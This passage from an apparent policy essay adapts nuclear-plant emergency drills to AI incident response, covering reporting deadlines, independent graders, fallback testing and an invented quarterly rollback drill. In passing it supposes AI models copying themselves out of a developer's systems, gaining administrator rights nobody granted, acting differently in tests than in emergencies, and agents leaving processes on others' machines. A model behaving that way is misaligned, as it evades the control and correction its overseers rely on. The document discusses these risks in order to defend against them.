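The main difficulty is that the result of a successful exercise goes out of date quickly. A nuclear plant keeps much the same pumps for decades, but a developer may replace the model, the software that runs it and half of the on-call team between two exercises. This is a good reason to hold exercises more often and to add one after any large change, such as an agreement with a new cloud partner. Some of the learning does last. An engineer who finds out during an exercise that she has the authority to order a rollback will still know it after the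 model is replaced.

### A time limit for raising the alarm

A nuclear plant has 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to notify the authorities. An AI developer could have similar limits, perhaps an hour for each step, starting when an alert arrives. Timed drills would show whether the night staff can recognize a serious alert and whether anyone answers when they report it.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a looser limit. Developers would have to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", and an incident would be any event that weakens a claim in it. If a developer had claimed that its safeguards stop users from getting help with biological weapons, it would have to report a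 user who got past them. A grader could check fairly easily whether an event had to be reported, by comparing it with the claims the developer had already written.

However, AI incidents are hard to classify. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts them with nuclear incidents, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's computers but be unable to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how dangerous it was. If staff had to classify such an event within an hour, they might raise so many false alarms that officials stopped paying attention.

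The scales that researchers have proposed would not help much in that first hour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes minor deviations from "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain with difficulty, and from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. The scale in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is based on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which responders may not know until much later. A nuclear plant's emergency action levels are based on conditions that staff can observe at the time. A developer could choose similar triggers, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it.

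Staff could also notify the authorities before finishing their diagnosis. The first message need only include which trigger tripped, when it tripped and whom to call. The authorities can then get their own people ready, and stand them down if a later message shows they aren't needed.

The people who receive these messages need practice too. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the United States, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an AI crisis scenario four times as a simulated meeting of the National Security Council's leading members. Such exercises prepare governments for hard decisions, but they don't test whether a duty officer will open a developer's email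 in the middle of the night.

### Graders and published results

An outside grader would choose the time of an exercise, watch the response and read the alert logs afterward. The grader could then check whether the company's own account of its mistakes was complete, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. The grader needs to know only when the alert arrived, who answered, what they decided and when the last copy stopped, which answers the objection developers will raise about exposing their secrets.

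It may be harder to find graders who are both competent and independent. The agenda by Gekker and colleagues has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND had reviewers with no financial interest check it. That safeguard is reasonable for a paper, but a grader who hopes for a contract from the same developer next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the graders and paying them from a fund that every large developer pays into.

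Developers could also publish the basic facts about their exercises each quarter, so that customers and regulators could see whether a company was getting faster or slower. Publishing these facts risks helping attackers, and Mengesha says companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because vague commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha's proposed registry is one model for sharing some of the information. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for set scenarios, covering what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. A public authority would look for gaps between the plans, and the scenarios would be updated using feedback from drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted. Developers could treat exercise results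 similarly, giving the details only to the regulator and publishing the total time once they had fixed the worst faults.

Mengesha also suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when one of their own triggers was met. This might work for real emergencies, but companies shouldn't be fined for failing a drill, because they would then make their drills easier. Fines for skipping a drill or hiding the result would not create this incentive.

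### Testing the fallback

Surveillance tests of a developer's fallback, the previous version of its model, should probably be more frequent than a nuclear plant's monthly generator tests, because software changes faster. Suppose that hidden faults appear in the fallback at a steady rate of two a year, and that every test finds them. By the formula used earlier for generators, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), the fallback would be broken for this share of the time:

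| Time between tests | λT | Share of the time the fallback would not work |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.5 | 21% |
| One month | 0.17 | 8% |
| One week | 0.04 | 2% |

The fault rate is invented, but at any similar rate a quarterly test would leave long gaps. Engineers can automate the test and run it on spare machines without taking the fallback out of service, so a weekly or even daily test is realistic.

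A test on a few spare machines doesn't show that the old version could serve millions of customers at once, and it would be expensive to keep enough hardware idle for a test at that scale. Developers could send a small share of real requests to the old version every week and test it under full load in an occasional full-scale exercise.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor has a known safe state, in which control rods have stopped the chain reaction and pumps keep the fuel cool, and engineers know how long the cooling must last. An AI model may have no equivalent, because other services depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but *Deployment Corrections* points out that few businesses had come to rely on them by then. Shutting down a model that helps to run an ambulance service could lead to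 deaths. *Deployment Corrections* therefore recommends that such customers keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

Even with fallbacks, the right response depends on the incident. In one of the framework's cases, the developer limits the number of requests from everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. In another, it cuts off approved customers too, because attackers might take over their accounts. In the antiviral case, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model might behave the same way, so a rollback drill would have prepared it for the wrong action.

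A reactor also stays in one place, while a popular model may run on the developer's servers, at several cloud companies and in customers' own systems. The framework recommends that developers keep a record of every host and require partners that hold the model's weights to comply with a decision to withdraw it. Exercises should include those partners, since a contract doesn't show how quickly they would act.

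*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes the usual response tools as minimal or non-existent for models with downloadable weights. The developer of such a model can practice warning users and closing its own service, but it should not report this as a successful withdrawal, because people who downloaded the weights would still have them.

Finally, Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests, so a model that stops when told to in a drill might not stop in an emergency.

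### A quarterly rollback drill

Suppose a developer keeps its weights private and agrees to roll back its newest model once a quarter, within 12 hours of an unannounced alert. An outside observer chooses when to send the alert, which is realistic but marked as a drill so that nobody calls the police. Customers know from their contracts that drills take place, but not when. The developer doesn't switch hospitals and utilities to the older model during drills, but its staff must still phone them to ask whether their fallbacks are ready. The events below are invented.

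| Time on Sunday | What happens | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | The observer reports that the model is helping attackers break into a water company | 0 |
| 2:34 a.m. | The engineer on call answers | 24 minutes |
| 5:50 a.m. | A deputy orders the rollback, after staff fail to reach the executive in charge | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 11:25 a.m. | The last cloud partner switches its customers to the previous version | 9 hours 15 minutes |
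| 1:05 p.m. | The observer finds a research tool inside the company that still uses the withdrawn model | 10 hours 55 minutes |
| 2:55 p.m. | Engineers stop the tool | 12 hours 45 minutes |

The developer failed by 45 minutes. If it had counted only customers, it would have reported a pass with almost three hours to spare. The observer found the research tool by checking which machines had recently loaded the model's weights, rather than relying on the company's own list of copies. Letting the night team leader order the rollback, as in the antiviral case, would have been easier than making the software faster, and the developer would probably have passed, because staff spent three hours and 16 minutes getting a decision.

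The published result might read, "We tested a full rollback on a weekend, without notice. The rollback took 9 hours 15 minutes for customers and 12 hours 45 minutes for all copies. The test failed. We have since added a missing tool to the inventory and authorized night staff to order a rollback." A customer could learn more from this than from a statement that the company "has the ability" to roll back its models.

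This kind of drill would reveal an unanswered phone, a missing deputy, a broken fallback, a slow partner or a forgotten internal copy. It would also test developers' existing claims. For example, OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it has escalation thresholds, and an observer could check whether anyone acts when one is reached.

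The drill would miss other failures. Because the observer gives staff a clear alert, the drill doesn't test the monitoring or whether staff would act on a less alarming warning. OpenAI's responders did not act on such a warning in June 2026. The drill also doesn't show whether the older model has the same fault, or what an agent may have left running on other people's computers.

With four drills a year, the developer would have ten results in two and a half years, while a nuclear plant needs 20 years to get that many. But the earlier calculation of what ten passes can prove assumes that the system stays the same throughout, which is much less true of a model than of a reactor.

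### What the drill would cost

If customers spent 12 hours on the older model in each drill, they would lose the newer one for about half a percent of the year:

(4 × 12) ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.5%

Most customers would notice a slightly worse product rather than an outage, but software built around the newer model's features could break. A developer could limit the damage by switching only a small share of its customers to the fallback in three of the four drills and everyone in the fourth. The three smaller drills would still test the people and the decision to switch, but they would be a weak test of whether the fallback can carry the full load.

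A company that holds such drills when its competitors do not has an expense they avoid. *Deployment Corrections* raises the concern that cautious developers will lose customers to less cautious ones when they restrict a model, and developers that hold drills could lose customers in the same way. Requiring all developers to hold drills would remove this disadvantage, but no current American or European law on frontier AI does so.

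A less obvious risk is that staff may start practicing for the published number. They might keep the old version ready only because a drill is due that quarter, or leave research tools off the inventory to make the last copy easier to find. They might also get so used to rolling back that they do it in an incident where blocking one account would have been enough. Publishing the share of on-call staff who took part would make it harder to rely on one well-rehearsed team, as the NRC's participation indicator does for nuclear plants. The observer could also vary the alerts and occasionally plant a false alarm, which staff would pass only by investigating and leaving the model running.
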